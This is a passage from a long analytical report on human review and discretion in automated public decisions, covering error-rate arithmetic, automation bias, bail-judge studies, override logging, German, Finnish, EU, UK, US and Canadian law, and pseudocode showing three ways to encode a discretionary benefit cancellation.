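| 5% | 60% | 4% | 30 | 38 | 50 | 58 |
| 1% | 60% | 4% | 6 | 40 | 10 | 44 |
| 10% | 60% | 4% | 60 | 36 | 100 | 76 |
| 5% | 80% | 4% | 40 | 38 | 50 | 48 |
| 5% | 60% | 2% | 30 | 19 | 50 | 39 |

Review by these reviewers helps only if the software is wrong more than 6.25 per cent of the time. Teaching them to leave correct decisions alone (the last row) does more good than teaching them to catch more errors (the row above it), because far more of the software's decisions are correct than wrong.

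Reviewers therefore have to be more careful as software improves, but they tend to become less careful. *What is Human in Judgment* (2026), a study of military cadets and the public, cites research by Lyell and Coiera, who found that people make more mistakes of this kind when automation is consistently accurate. If the software's error rate fell to 1 per cent and the detection rate to 30 per cent, review would help only if staff left at least 99.7 per cent of correct decisions alone.

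The formula gives every error the same weight, but some errors do more harm than others. If the 30 errors that staff fixed were false accusations of fraud and the 38 they created were $10 overpayments, the review would be well worth having.

Some of the best real counts of helpful and harmful overrides come from medicine, because researchers can often establish the right diagnosis. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) analysed seven studies in which doctors made a diagnosis, saw the answer of a real or simulated AI, and then gave a final answer. In the study of knee scans, the AI was wrong 306 times out of 1,548. The radiologists fixed 203 of those errors, about two-thirds, but overturned 249 of the AI's 1,242 correct answers, so the final diagnosis was wrong 352 times.

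Doctors who examined videos of colorectal lesions corrected only 42 per cent of the AI's errors, but they were more accurate than the AI overall because they overturned only 5.5 per cent of its correct answers. Their final diagnoses were right 80 per cent of the time, compared with 73 per cent for the AI and 77 per cent for the doctors before they saw its answer. In three of the seven studies, the final answers were more accurate than both the AI and the unaided doctors.

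A benefits agency can estimate how often its system makes mistakes by recalculating a random sample of decisions. To estimate how often reviewers correct mistakes and how often they override correct decisions, it can give them test files, some with planted errors. A software fault in Allegheny County created a similar test by accident. If reviewers know they are being tested, the results will probably overstate how well they normally perform.

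### Directing reviewers to likely errors

Review does less harm when staff check only decisions that are likely to be wrong. A simulation from November 2026 applied this idea to the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), which helps poor American households buy food. The federal government has always paid for SNAP benefits, but from October 2027 a state will have to pay a share if its overpayments and underpayments reach 6 per cent of benefits. This could cost some states more than a billion dollars a year.

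*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) compares two ways of directing experienced staff to errors before the state pays. A statistical risk score can identify cases likely to contain an error, but staff then have to search for it. A language model could instead read the file and flag a specific discrepancy, such as a wage that does not match the payslip.

In the simulation, the AI flags 80 per cent of the errors visible in the documents, 80 per cent of its flags are right, and staff fix 80 per cent of the real errors it flags. Out of 100 visible errors, the AI would flag 80 and staff would fix 64, while also checking 20 false flags. Chohlas-Wood took the payment errors from real government audits, but assumed these rates without running a language model on any case files.

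Of the 27 jurisdictions that started at or above 6 per cent, risk scores alone brought 25 below that threshold and AI flags alone brought 19. Using both brought down 26, all except Washington, D.C. Where risk scores alone and the combination both met the threshold, risk scores alone typically took about seven times as much staff time. Part of that difference comes from assuming that staff can check a flag in five minutes, but need ten minutes to search one part of a file and have only a 50 per cent chance of fixing any error there. The combination still took less staff time in most places when Chohlas-Wood varied the assumptions one at a time.

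The simulation does not allow for staff who "correct" a payment that was already right. This omission matters little if the flags are accurate. If staff wrongly changed the payment on a quarter of the 20 false flags, they would create 5 errors while fixing 64. But if only 20 per cent of flags were right, there would be 320 false ones, and the same staff would create 80 errors. A state should therefore test the flags on its own files before relying on the savings. It would still need people to look for income the applicant never mentioned, because the documents would contain no sign of it.

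### When people defer to the software

Automation bias lowers the detection rate. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, there is evidence of it in AI-assisted decisions, including medical diagnosis, but its strength seems to depend on the task, the interface and whether people are accountable for the result. People may be especially prone to it when they use fixed-rule software. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026), an analysis of what could go wrong with a rule-based tool called Avola, suggests that caseworkers may trust the tool too much because it seems simply to implement the law. This is plausible, given how staff accepted Australia's income apportionment, but the analysis did not measure how often it happens.

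Other studies find little blind deference to algorithms. In two experiments, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc showed people a prediction of a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence. People were no more inclined to follow the prediction when it came from an algorithm than when it came from a human expert. In the second experiment, they were more willing to accept a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. Following advice when it fits what one already believes is called selective adherence. It did not differ significantly between algorithmic and human advice.

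*‘Just like I thought’* reports similar behavior among Dutch police officers in an experiment with a mock predictive policing system. They trusted and followed recommendations that matched their professional intuition, and explaining the recommendations did not affect their trust. Such officers may catch errors that strike them as odd but are unlikely to catch errors they would have made themselves.

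Agencies should calculate how often staff detect errors separately for different groups of people. An overall detection rate of 60 per cent could mean 70 per cent for two-thirds of claimants and 40 per cent for a minority whom staff distrust. Agencies could measure this gap by planting the same errors in files with different names.

American judges seem more likely to ignore algorithms than to defer to them. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on risk scores in criminal courts, found frequent overrides and little sign of over-reliance. In the first randomised field trial, which covered 1,891 cases, judges who saw the algorithm's recommendations followed them 70 per cent of the time. Their error rates in predicting reoffending did not differ significantly from those of judges who did not see the recommendations.

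The largest review of people working with AI covers more than automated decisions about individuals, but its results are consistent with the formula. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) combined 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI. On average, people using AI did about half a standard deviation better than people alone, a moderate improvement. In the 171 results that also measured the AI alone, people using AI did about a third of a standard deviation worse than the better of the person or the AI alone.

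An earlier meta-analysis by the same researchers, mostly of older kinds of AI, helps to explain this. According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), combining a person with an AI improved on the better of the two when the person was more accurate, and made results worse when the AI was more accurate. A person checking a more accurate system has few errors to fix and many correct answers that they could wrongly change.

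These averages cover very different tasks, and AI agents did the screening and data extraction for the new review, with only small checks by the researchers. The averages do not justify removing people from any particular system. But an agency that cites human review as a safeguard should compare the reviewed decisions with the software's own decisions and with those staff made before they had the software. Vaccaro and colleagues also found better results where people and AI handled different parts of a task. For Ms Hale's missed appointment, software might compare the dates while a person asks about the bus.

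### Testing discretion without an error rate

Suppose Ms Hale overslept, and the statute allows the agency to stop her payment but does not require it to. The software recommends stopping the payment, but a caseworker gives her a warning instead. Both results are lawful, so the caseworker has neither fixed an error nor created one, and the formula cannot be used to score the decision. If the agency asked a panel of experienced officials what they would have done and counted every disagreement as an error, it would be measuring how conventional the caseworker is.

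Some parts of a discretionary decision can still be wrong. If the caseworker thought Ms Hale had missed three appointments when she had missed one, the agency can count that as an error in the usual way. It can also check whether the choices themselves are consistent, rest on relevant reasons, differ between groups and serve the purpose for which the power was given.

To test consistency, the agency can give the same 100 files to two caseworkers who do not confer. If each gives a warning in 60 of them, they would agree in about 52 cases by chance. Agreement in only 55 would mean that a claimant's result depends largely on who opens the file. Agreement in 90 would show much greater consistency. If they agreed in all 100, the agency should check whether staff are fettering their discretion by following an unwritten rule instead of considering each individual.

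Reading the recorded reasons for an override can reveal that one of them was irrelevant, but people do not always write down, or even know, why they decided as they did. A stricter check is to change one fact in a test file and see whether the decision changes. A different surname for the claimant should never change it, though the fact that the claimant has a sick child sometimes should.

Finding disparities in overrides requires data from many real cases. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe research by Stevenson and Doleac on criminal sentencing in Virginia, where judges received an algorithm's advice. Age, marital status, employment and race all predicted when judges would depart from the advice. Race was associated with longer sentences for Black defendants, while the other characteristics were associated with leniency. Judges may consider punishment and deterrence in sentencing, so a prediction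 of reoffending cannot show that any one sentence was wrong. The pattern gives the court good reason to investigate, but it does not prove discrimination, since judges may have known things the researchers did not.

An agency must decide what a power is for before it can test whether caseworkers' choices about using it serve that purpose. If the threat of losing a payment is meant to get people to appointments, the agency can compare later attendance among people who got warnings and people who lost payments. The comparison is fairest if cases go to strict and lenient caseworkers at random, since otherwise staff may give warnings to the people who were most likely to attend anyway. If warnings work just as well, that would be a reason to change the guidance, but it would not make an earlier decision to stop someone's payment unlawful.

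### Why bail judges depart from a score

Researchers have come closest to scoring discretionary choices in bail cases, where a judge decides whether to release a defendant before trial. Bail judges have discretion, but in some places the law gives them only one aim. In the city studied in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023), judges could consider only the risk that a defendant would miss court or be arrested for a new crime. The researchers caution that their method does not suit decisions with several lawful aims, such as sentencing.

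A judge may depart from a risk score because she knows something it leaves out, has a different aim, weighs the evidence badly, or is affected by noise, such as an unrelated case that upset her that morning. A court would want to encourage well-informed departures and discourage noisy ones, but a count of overrides doesn't distinguish between them.

The study covered 37,855 cases and 62 judges between 2016 and 2020. Judges overrode 18 per cent of the algorithm's recommendations, including 12 per cent of those for release and 54 per cent of those for detention. Some judges might simply have been more lenient than the people who set the algorithm's cut-off.

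To separate leniency from skill, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For a judge who releases 83 of every 100 defendants, they compared the misconduct rate with what it would be if the 83 with the lowest risk scores were released. If the judge ranks defendants as the algorithm does but uses a more lenient cut-off, both release the same people and the misconduct rates match. If the judge's rate is higher, she has released riskier people than the algorithm would have.

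Judges are hard to compare with the algorithm because it would release some people whom they jailed, and nobody can see whether those people would have missed court. The share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could be anything from 0 to 98 per cent, depending on whether one assumes that none or all of the jailed people would have come to court.

The researchers got round this by using the court's almost random assignment of cases, which meant that strict and lenient judges saw similar defendants. Suppose that, among defendants below a certain risk score, the misconduct rate of those released is 14 per cent for judges who release 80 per cent and 15 per cent for judges who release 90 per cent. Extending that trend suggests a rate of 16 per cent if everyone below that score were released, as the algorithm would do. The method depends on the trend continuing, but several ways of extending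 it gave similar results.

Misconduct was 2.4 percentage points higher under the judges' decisions than it would have been if the algorithm had released the same number of people. Ninety per cent of judges did worse than the algorithm and 10 per cent did better. Nearly 70 per cent made overrides that were no better than random. The estimates for individual judges were too imprecise to identify reliably which judges did better than the algorithm, so the court could not use these estimates to decide who should be allowed to override.

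Skilled and unskilled judges overrode the algorithm at similar rates and used the information in its score similarly, but they differed in how they used information the algorithm did not have. Less skilled judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which predicted little, and too little to warning signs noted by court staff. They also jailed more low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which someone else had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, even though that arrest provided almost no information about the later defendants.

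Judges' other aims can also matter, even where the law forbids them. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain just before the vote, but soon returned to normal. Misconduct hardly changed. Albright found in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* that recommending leniency increased lenient bail decisions by 30 to 40 per cent in borderline cases. Albright suggests that a recommendation changes the consequences of a decision for the judge, perhaps because she can point to it if something goes wrong. A judge who follows the software may therefore be protecting herself, so a high rate of agreement is poor evidence that she finds it accurate.

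Rambachan (2022), in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, made weaker assumptions about judges' aims and asked whether any consistent preferences and private information could explain their decisions. Without some limit on what judges might care about and what jailed defendants might have done if released, some combination of preferences and private information can explain any pattern of decisions.

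Rambachan therefore assumed that a judge might treat people differently by race and age, for example, but that a record of missed court dates mattered only as evidence of risk. The test checks whether the judge released defendants who were more likely to miss court than those she jailed. Suppose that, among people of the same race and age group, 35 per cent of the high-risk defendants she released missed court, while at most 25 per cent of the low-risk defendants she jailed would have done so. If she had jailed some of the first group instead of some of the second, she would have jailed fewer people who would have turned up, so neither her preferences nor any private information can explain her choices. Rambachan calculated the upper limit for jailed defendants from the decisions of more lenient judges who saw similar cases.

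Rambachan applied this test to the 25 New York City judges who heard the most cases between 2008 and 2013, a total of 243,118. At least 20 per cent made systematic mistakes about who would miss court, because they reacted too little to the difference between low-risk and high-risk defendants. This is consistent with the finding that 90 per cent of judges elsewhere did worse than an algorithm, because Rambachan counted only judges whose mistakes could not be accounted for by any permitted explanation. The other judges may have made mistakes that the test could not prove.

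The results support limited automation. Letting an algorithm decide only the very high-risk and very low-risk cases in which these judges made mistakes worked at least as well as leaving every case to the judges. Replacing the judges completely could make outcomes better or worse, depending on how harmful one considers jailing someone compared with a missed court date. Predictions can't determine how to weigh those harms, which is a good reason to leave that judgment to an accountable person.

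### What an override log must record

Angelova and colleagues could study the judges' private information only because court staff had recorded details such as homelessness and threats to witnesses in a report on each defendant. Most agencies' logs contain much less. An entry such as "Overridden by staff", with a name and a date, does not show whether the official corrected an error or used discretion.

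One useful test is to fix any wrong data or code and run the software again before anyone exercises discretion. If the new result matches the official's final decision, the change was a correction. Any remaining difference comes from a judgment, a discretionary choice or an exception. The log below shows how this would work for Ms Hale, whose payment continues in both cases.

| Entry in the log | Wrong appointment date | Overslept, and the statute says "may stop" |
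|---|---|---|
| Software's result and version | Stop payment, version 4.1 | Stop payment, version 4.1 |
| Official's view before seeing the result | She attended | No good reason, but a warning is enough |
| Input or code changed | Date, from the 12th to the 14th | None |
| Evidence | Appointment letter | Her account and attendance record |
| Result when the software runs again | Continue payment | Stop payment |
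| Final decision | Continue payment | Continue payment, with a warning |
| Legal power used | None needed | The word "may" in the statute |
| Reason for the choice | None needed | First missed appointment in two years |
| Follow-up | Look for other wrong dates | Compare with similar claimants |

If a case involves both a wrong date and a discretionary choice, the official should make two entries in the log. If the software encodes a misreading of the law, rerunning it will not help until someone fixes the error, so the log also needs a field for the affected provision.

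Recording the official's view before showing the system's result takes time, so an agency might do it only for a sample of cases. Without that record, nobody can tell whether an official who accepted a result agreed with it or deferred to it. In the knee scan study, radiologists abandoned a wrong answer 46 times and a right answer 21 times after seeing the AI's result. The researchers could count these changes only because the radiologists had answered before seeing it.

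The causes of error should come from a fixed list, so that analysts can count them. SNAP auditors already have one. They record which part of the case was wrong, such as wages or housing costs, and then the cause, such as a data entry error, a misapplied policy or a programming error. The list has no code for a lawful choice, so an agency would have to add separate codes for open terms, discretion and exceptions. Someone other than the official should recode a sample, since probation officers often filed overrides under the wrong heading.

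The log must also include later outcomes, such as appeal rulings, and a random sample of the decisions that staff left unchanged. An agency that examines only its overrides can count the errors its staff fixed and created, but it cannot calculate the share of errors that staff caught, because the errors they missed produced no overrides.

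## What the law requires of automated decisions that involve discretion

Few laws require an agency to check whether its overrides improve decisions. None of the 41 policies in Green's 2022 survey required an agency to test how well its staff could work with an algorithm before adopting it. Policymakers mostly assumed that adding a person would help.

Twenty of the policies restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means. Fourteen emphasise human discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human input. They specify little about what the person should do, and several treat discretion as a way to catch the software's mistakes.

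### Discretion as a remedy for mistakes

Ten of the 14 policies that emphasise discretion concern risk scores in American criminal justice and child protection. One comes from Northpointe, which developed COMPAS, a score that predicts whether police will arrest a defendant within two years. Northpointe acknowledges that the score can be wrong, and wants staff to "use their professional judgment and override the computed risk as appropriate". Allegheny County argued that its screening tool would have few if any unintended bad effects, because workers were willing to use their discretion.

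Discretion is a poor remedy for a wrong score. Suppose COMPAS rates a man as high risk because his file contains someone else's conviction. A judge with wide sentencing discretion may still give him a longer sentence because nothing in the file looks odd, while a clerk with no say over the sentence could correct the score by comparing two dates of birth.

The Wisconsin Supreme Court relied on the same remedy in *State v. Loomis* (2016). It allowed judges to consider COMPAS scores in sentencing as long as they used their own discretion, and required that the scores come with a list of concerns about the tool. But a judge can't learn from a general warning whether a particular defendant's score is wrong. The court also upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed it without the score. Green calls this reasoning circular, because a score that may not change any sentence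 is useless. This criticism is a little unfair, since the court let scores inform a sentence alongside other evidence. Still, the court gave judges little guidance on how much weight they could give a score.

Policies that call for "meaningful" human input generally specify that the reviewer should have the competence and authority to disagree with the algorithm, understand how it works, and consider all the relevant information instead of relying on its output. Under some guidance, decisions should count as solely automated if reviewers agree with the algorithm too often.

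How often staff agree with the software is a bad test of whether they are correcting its errors. If software applies a fixed rule and gets it right 99 times in 100, a perfect reviewer will agree with it 99 per cent of the time. The agreement rate is more useful where the law leaves officials a choice. If they have considered the circumstances of 1,000 people and followed the software's recommendation every time, they may not have been making a choice.

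### Green's case against relying on human oversight

The first of Green's two criticisms of these policies is that people mostly cannot do what the policies require. For example, police in London who checked matches from a live facial recognition system judged three times as many matches to be correct as actually were. Explaining an algorithm's output does not reliably help, and in some experiments it made people trust wrong recommendations more.

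The second criticism is that promising human oversight makes a flawed system seem safe to adopt, and shifts the blame to frontline staff when the system fails. After Detroit police wrongly arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work. Yet the chief had said that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. The detective could have investigated more carefully, but someone more senior had decided to buy the system.

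Green would require an agency's leaders to justify an algorithm in writing before adopting it for high-stakes decisions. Some uses would be prohibited. For the rest, the agency would consider how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. A reliable algorithm could largely take over decisions that need little discretion. People would decide alone when a decision needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is unreliable. They would also decide alone in the mixed cases, unless research showed that the algorithm improved their decisions.

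Under Green's proposal, an agency that planned to have staff oversee an algorithm would first run experiments, perhaps with members of the public and then with practitioners. The public or an elected body would have to approve the agency's justification. Green models this approval on Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments need the council's approval before they use surveillance technology.

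The evidence on human oversight is less bleak than it was in 2022, since the Colorado trial found that child protection teams did better with a score they were free to ignore. This weakens Green's first criticism more than his proposal, because he wants agencies to run trials of that kind. Leaving people to decide alone is also a questionable default when their decisions are poor, as they were for most of the bail judges whom researchers compared with an algorithm.

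Green rates the need for discretion once for each decision, although one decision often contains several tasks. Ms Hale's case, for example, involves both comparing dates and judging her explanation about the bus. An agency would do better to rate each task separately, because a single rating would either have people compare dates needlessly or let software judge her explanation.

Public approval might not expose a legal mistake either. A council could have read a full account of Australia's income apportionment and approved it if nobody had compared the method with the Act. But Green is right that whoever buys a system should answer for it. A caseworker cannot make up for a decision to buy bad software, and a policy that only requires her to be present does not hold the buyer responsible enough.

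### Germany's exclusion of discretion

Since 2017, section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act has allowed an authority to issue a decision entirely by automatic means only if a legal provision permits it and there is "neither discretion nor a margin of assessment" (translated from the text in Lexmea's *VwVfG Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz*). The amendments in Bundesgesetzblatt's *Gesetz für den Bürokratierückbau im Bereich des Bundesministeriums des Innern* (2026) left the section unchanged.

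Discretion here means a choice about the result. An authority has a margin of assessment when the courts leave it some freedom to decide whether an open term applies, as they do with examination marks. For most open terms, German courts decide the question fully for themselves, so the authority has no such margin.

The notice demanding Germany's public broadcasting fee is one of the few decisions that German authorities fully automate. The relevant provision, Gesetze Bayern's *§ 10a Vollständig automatisierter Erlass von Bescheiden*, repeats the exclusion in section 35a. When a household has not paid for three months, the rules determine the amount it owes, so software can issue the notice. If the law said that the broadcaster "may" let the household pay in instalments, a person would have to decide whether to allow it.

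If the law said that the broadcaster must exempt anyone in "particular hardship", and courts could fully review its decision, the broadcaster would have no choice of result and no margin of assessment. The wording of section 35a would then let software decide what counts as hardship. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer (2026), in *Germany*, discuss the same problem with the phrase "prevailing public interest", which they consider beyond the capabilities of algorithms. They would like to read the section as barring software from applying such terms too, but concede that its legislative history does not support this.

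Section 35a therefore gives more protection to the choice between issuing a warning and stopping a payment than to the judgment about the cancelled bus. The drafters based this distinction on how far a court can review a decision rather than on whether a program can make it.

The exclusion of discretionary decisions from full automation also has unclear limits. Lawyers speak of discretion "reduced to zero" when the law says "may" but only one choice would be lawful in the circumstances, and full automation may then be allowed. But somebody has to know that no unusual fact makes another choice lawful. Internal guidelines that commit an authority to using its discretion in a certain way are a borderline case, according to Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer. If such guidelines were enough, an authority could remove the legal obstacle to automation by writing itself a rigid policy, which in English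 law could unlawfully fetter its discretion.

The strict wording of section 35a also does not apply to tax and social benefits, the areas with the most routine decisions. Germany has separate procedural codes for these, which allow full automation as long as there is no reason for an official to handle the individual case. Seven states have copied section 35a into their own laws, but Bavaria has not. Its 2022 law instead requires authorities to check regularly that their algorithms are appropriate, objective and cost-effective, and to offer advice and hearings offline.

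Looser wording can help the person affected. If Ms Hale's case arose under the German social code, her cancelled bus would be a good reason for an official to handle it, whether or not a court could fully review the result. The general act and the social code also require authorities to consider relevant facts that a person supplies and the automated procedure would miss. Tax law is more specific about how a case reaches an official. The office's risk software may flag the return, staff may pick it at random, or the taxpayer may use a special section of the form to ask for a person to handle it. The taxpayer's request matters most in unusual circumstances, because risk software can flag only what its designers thought to look for.

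An authority that automates a decision without the required legal basis acts unlawfully, but the decision is usually not void, and a court may disregard the breach as an error of form. If the decision called for discretion or a margin of assessment, however, nobody has made the judgment that the law required, so the decision has a flaw of substance and may be void.

All these limits concern full automation. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer find no strong barriers in German law to software that recommends a result to an official, although they warn that officials may stop using their discretion and just accept the recommendation. Australia's unlawful jobseeker cancellations would probably have fallen outside section 35a, because an official worked on every case. A German jobseeker would have had to argue, as an Australian one could, that the official never exercised the discretion.

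### Finland's case-specific consideration

Finland's rules on automated administrative decisions, in force since May 2023, are better suited to cases of that kind. Under section 53e of the Administrative Procedure Act (Finlex, 2003), an authority may automatically decide a matter that "does not include matters that require case-specific consideration", or one in which an official has already assessed the parts that do.

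This rule covers both whether the cancelled bus gave Ms Hale a good reason and which penalty to choose, because both depend on the individual case. An official could make both decisions, including whether to stop her payment, and software could then calculate the amount and send the notice. But an authority that copied the Australian jobseeker workflow would break the rule, because no official in that workflow assessed whether to cancel a payment.

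Somebody still has to recognise which matters need consideration. The Australian agencies believed that cancellation was automatic, and a Finnish agency with the same belief would see no reason to refer cases to an official. Finnish law reduces this risk somewhat by requiring automated decisions to follow processing rules that the authority has derived in advance from the applicable law, which lets a lawyer compare the rules with the statute. The requirement also largely rules out systems that learn their own rules from past cases. Traficom, the Finnish transport and communications agency, does not use learning AI for its automated decisions and passes cases that need individual assessment to an official.

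In Finland, as in Germany, a decision that a person approves falls outside the rules on automatic decisions. At the Finnish Patent and Registration Office (PRH), software sometimes prepares a draft that an officer verifies and finalises. The rules do not distinguish between an officer who checks the draft carefully and one who only presses a button.

Finland has stricter rules about what happens after an automated decision. A person who receives one must be able to demand a correction of any part of it free of charge, and the authority generally cannot decide that claim automatically. The law does not require this safeguard when the software has granted everything the person asked for and the decision affects nobody else. The authority must also state in the notice that the decision was automated. This would have helped the people in New South Wales who did not know that software had emptied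 their bank accounts.

Special legislation can change the details. Since January 2024, Finnish Customs has been able to approve some requests for review automatically, but an official always issues a decision that goes against the customer. Officials therefore handle the cases where a mistake would hurt the customer. Errors in the customer's favour may go unnoticed, so an agency paying large benefits would need to check a sample of its approvals.

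### Reserving work for merit staff

The law governing SNAP, the American food assistance program, limits automation by specifying which employees must do the work, rather than which kinds of decision need a person. States must certify households using "merit system" staff, who are civil servants hired for their ability and protected from political pressure. Under guidance the US Department of Agriculture issued in January 2024, software can take over routine steps such as data entry, but merit staff remain responsible for interviewing applicants and deciding whether they are eligible.

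Suppose an applicant has recently left a job, and the state must decide whether she had "good cause". A program may copy her last wage from a payslip, while a merit employee hears why she left and decides whether the reason is good enough. Reserving the decision for a merit employee works well here, but the rule would also do so if the only issue were a mistyped wage, which needs no judgment. The rule also doesn't specify what the employee must consider, so a merit employee may approve whatever appears on the screen without exercising any judgment.

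### Rights to human involvement

Other laws let software decide, or come close to deciding, and require a person to be involved before or after. The table compares what four of these laws require of that person.

| | Must the person recheck the facts and the rule? | May the person choose differently? | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Implied by the right to contest, but not spelled out | Only where other law leaves a choice | In force since 2018 |
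| UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | Implied in the same way | Only where other law leaves a choice | Provisions on automated decisions in force since February 2026 |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Must be able to spot faults, but need not recheck every case | Must be able to override the output; legal authority comes from elsewhere | Originally due in August 2026; Commission proposed a delay |
| Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making | Not spelled out | Yes, within the governing statute, for high-impact decisions | In force |

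Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a significant decision "based solely on automated processing". The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must contain suitable safeguards.

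The reviewer presumably has to recheck the facts and the rule, because contesting a decision would be pointless if nobody checked whether it was wrong. The right to express a point of view suggests that the reviewer should also consider circumstances the software left out. But the article does not describe the review. The EU's newer Consumer Credit Directive at least requires lenders to review both the assessment and the decision.

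Green objects that an agency can avoid Article 22 by adding a person who does almost nothing, and that a right to intervention afterwards helps only people who know about it and have the means to use it. Regulators have tried to close the first gap by insisting that rubber-stamping does not count as human involvement. The EU's highest court went further in the SCHUFA case by treating a credit score as a decision when a lender draws strongly on it. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer cite a commentator who thinks this could weaken protection, because it is harder to prove that a score influenced a decision than that no person was involved.

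The United Kingdom has replaced Article 22 in its own version of the GDPR. Under the 2025 Act, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. This writes into statute the regulators' position that rubber-stamping is not meaningful involvement. The Act also lets organisations make more decisions by software alone, but keeps tighter limits on those that use sensitive data, such as health records. Organisations must tell people about solely automated decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

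Danielle Johnson's Universal Credit case is a good test of these rights. She could complain to an official, but on the Court of Appeal's reading of the regulations, that official had no power to change the result. A right to human intervention does not give the reviewer powers beyond those in benefits law. If the only problem had been that Ms Johnson's employer reported the wrong salary, the same right could have been enough to correct it.

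Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires the makers of high-risk AI systems, which include many used for public benefits and credit scoring, to design them so that people can oversee them. The person overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, watch for faults, stay alert to automation bias, and "disregard, override or reverse" its output. These abilities give that person the means to correct an error or make a different choice. But the technical ability to override an output does not make it lawful to do so, as the case of Australia's home care assessors shows.

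Article 14 would also not have covered several of the worst failures, because the Act excludes software that only carries out rules written entirely by people. It would probably not apply to a program that averaged annual income, as Robodebt did, or to one that cancelled payments after a third penalty.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying it until 2 December 2027 at the latest for uses such as benefits and credit. Whether the article already binds a benefits agency depends on whether the proposed delay was adopted.

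Canada's directive applies to federal agencies and requires more human involvement when a decision's likely impact is greater. For decisions likely to have a high or very high impact, the version that Green quotes requires "specific human intervention points" during the process and states that "the final decision must be made by a human". That person should be free to choose any result the statute permits, and should not knowingly approve one that rests on a wrong fact. But the directive's wording does not require them to check the original documents or compare the program with the law.

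They would have been useful in the jobseeker cancellations, where nobody made the final decision to cancel. If the agencies had treated the cancellations as high-impact decisions, somebody would have had to ask who was making the final decision.

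## Writing discretion into policy and code

When a law reserves a choice for a person, someone in the agency still has to create the instructions, screens and software that person will use to decide. These can be so restrictive that they leave no choice, or so loose that the result depends on who handles the case.

### Confining, structuring and checking

The best-known proposal for managing discretion is in *Discretionary Justice* (1969) by Kenneth Culp Davis, an American scholar of administrative law. Davis thought officials did the most injustice where rules gave them little guidance and emotion or favouritism could affect the result. He wanted to abolish unnecessary discretion and to confine, structure and check the rest. An agency confines discretion with rules that set its limits, structures it by making officials decide openly and give reasons, and checks it through supervision and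 review.

For example, an official may have the power to cancel a jobseeker's payment. A rule against cancelling it before the third missed appointment confines that power. Published factors for the official to consider, and written reasons for decisions, structure how the official uses it. Supervisors and tribunals check it, supervisors by reading a sample of the decisions and tribunals by hearing appeals.

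Davis wanted the best amount of control for each discretionary power, not necessarily the most. In a review also titled *Discretionary Justice*, Reiss (1970) objected that Davis never explained how to find that amount and offered no before-and-after evidence that his methods made decisions fairer. Reiss added that rules, like discretion, can cause injustice.

Another reviewer, Remington (1969), admired the book but doubted that legislatures could or should settle every question in advance. Legislatures write gambling laws broadly so that commercial gamblers cannot find loopholes, and they expect the police to leave social gambling alone. A precise law that spared a card game among friends might also protect a gambling business disguised as one.

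Remington preferred enforcement policies to be public. In 1961 the police chief of Madison, Wisconsin, said his officers would enforce a youth curfew only against young people who seemed to have no legitimate reason to be out. A newspaper called this "the road to anarchy". Remington praised the chief because people can argue about a policy only if they know what it is.

### One power in three programs

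Suppose a statute says that an agency "may cancel" the payment of a jobseeker who misses a third appointment without a reasonable excuse. Mr Osei admits that he forgot his third appointment. He starts a job in ten days and needs his next payment to cover train fares until his first wages arrive. If the agency cancels it, he could lose the job, even though the appointments were meant to help him find one. The people who wrote the agency's policy did not anticipate this situation.

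In each program below, an official has already decided whether there was a reasonable excuse and entered the answer. The first program treats "may" as "must".

```
if missed_appointments >= 3 and not reasonable_excuse:
    cancel_payment()
```

It cancels Mr Osei's payment. Australia's jobseeker software went on working like this after parliament had changed the word to "may".

The second program adds a list of exceptions.

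```
exceptions = [homeless, in_hospital, recently_bereaved, fleeing_violence]

if missed_appointments >= 3 and not reasonable_excuse:
    if any of exceptions applies:
        keep_payment()
    else:
        cancel_payment()
```

This program protects all homeless claimants alike, so it keeps paying a man whose homelessness had nothing to do with the appointment and who ignored several offers of help. Mr Osei loses his payment because his situation is not on the list. The agency can add "about to start work" afterwards, which will help others in his position but not people whose situations nobody foresaw.

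If officials may consider nothing outside the list, the agency has replaced their discretion with a longer rule. The rule may be a good one, but the statute gave officials discretion, and an agency that never looked beyond the list would probably be fettering it.

The third program stops and waits for an official.

```
if missed_appointments >= 3 and not reasonable_excuse:
    keep_paying()
    contact_claimant()
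    choice = ask_official("cancel", "warn", "take no action")
    reasons = require_written_reasons()
    record(choice, reasons, official)
    if choice == "cancel":
        cancel_payment()
```

This program has no field for a new job and does not need one, because an official contacts Mr Osei, hears about the job and decides whether a warning is enough. His payment continues in the meantime. The official might still cancel it out of haste or dislike, because the program can ensure that someone makes and records a decision but not that the decision is good.

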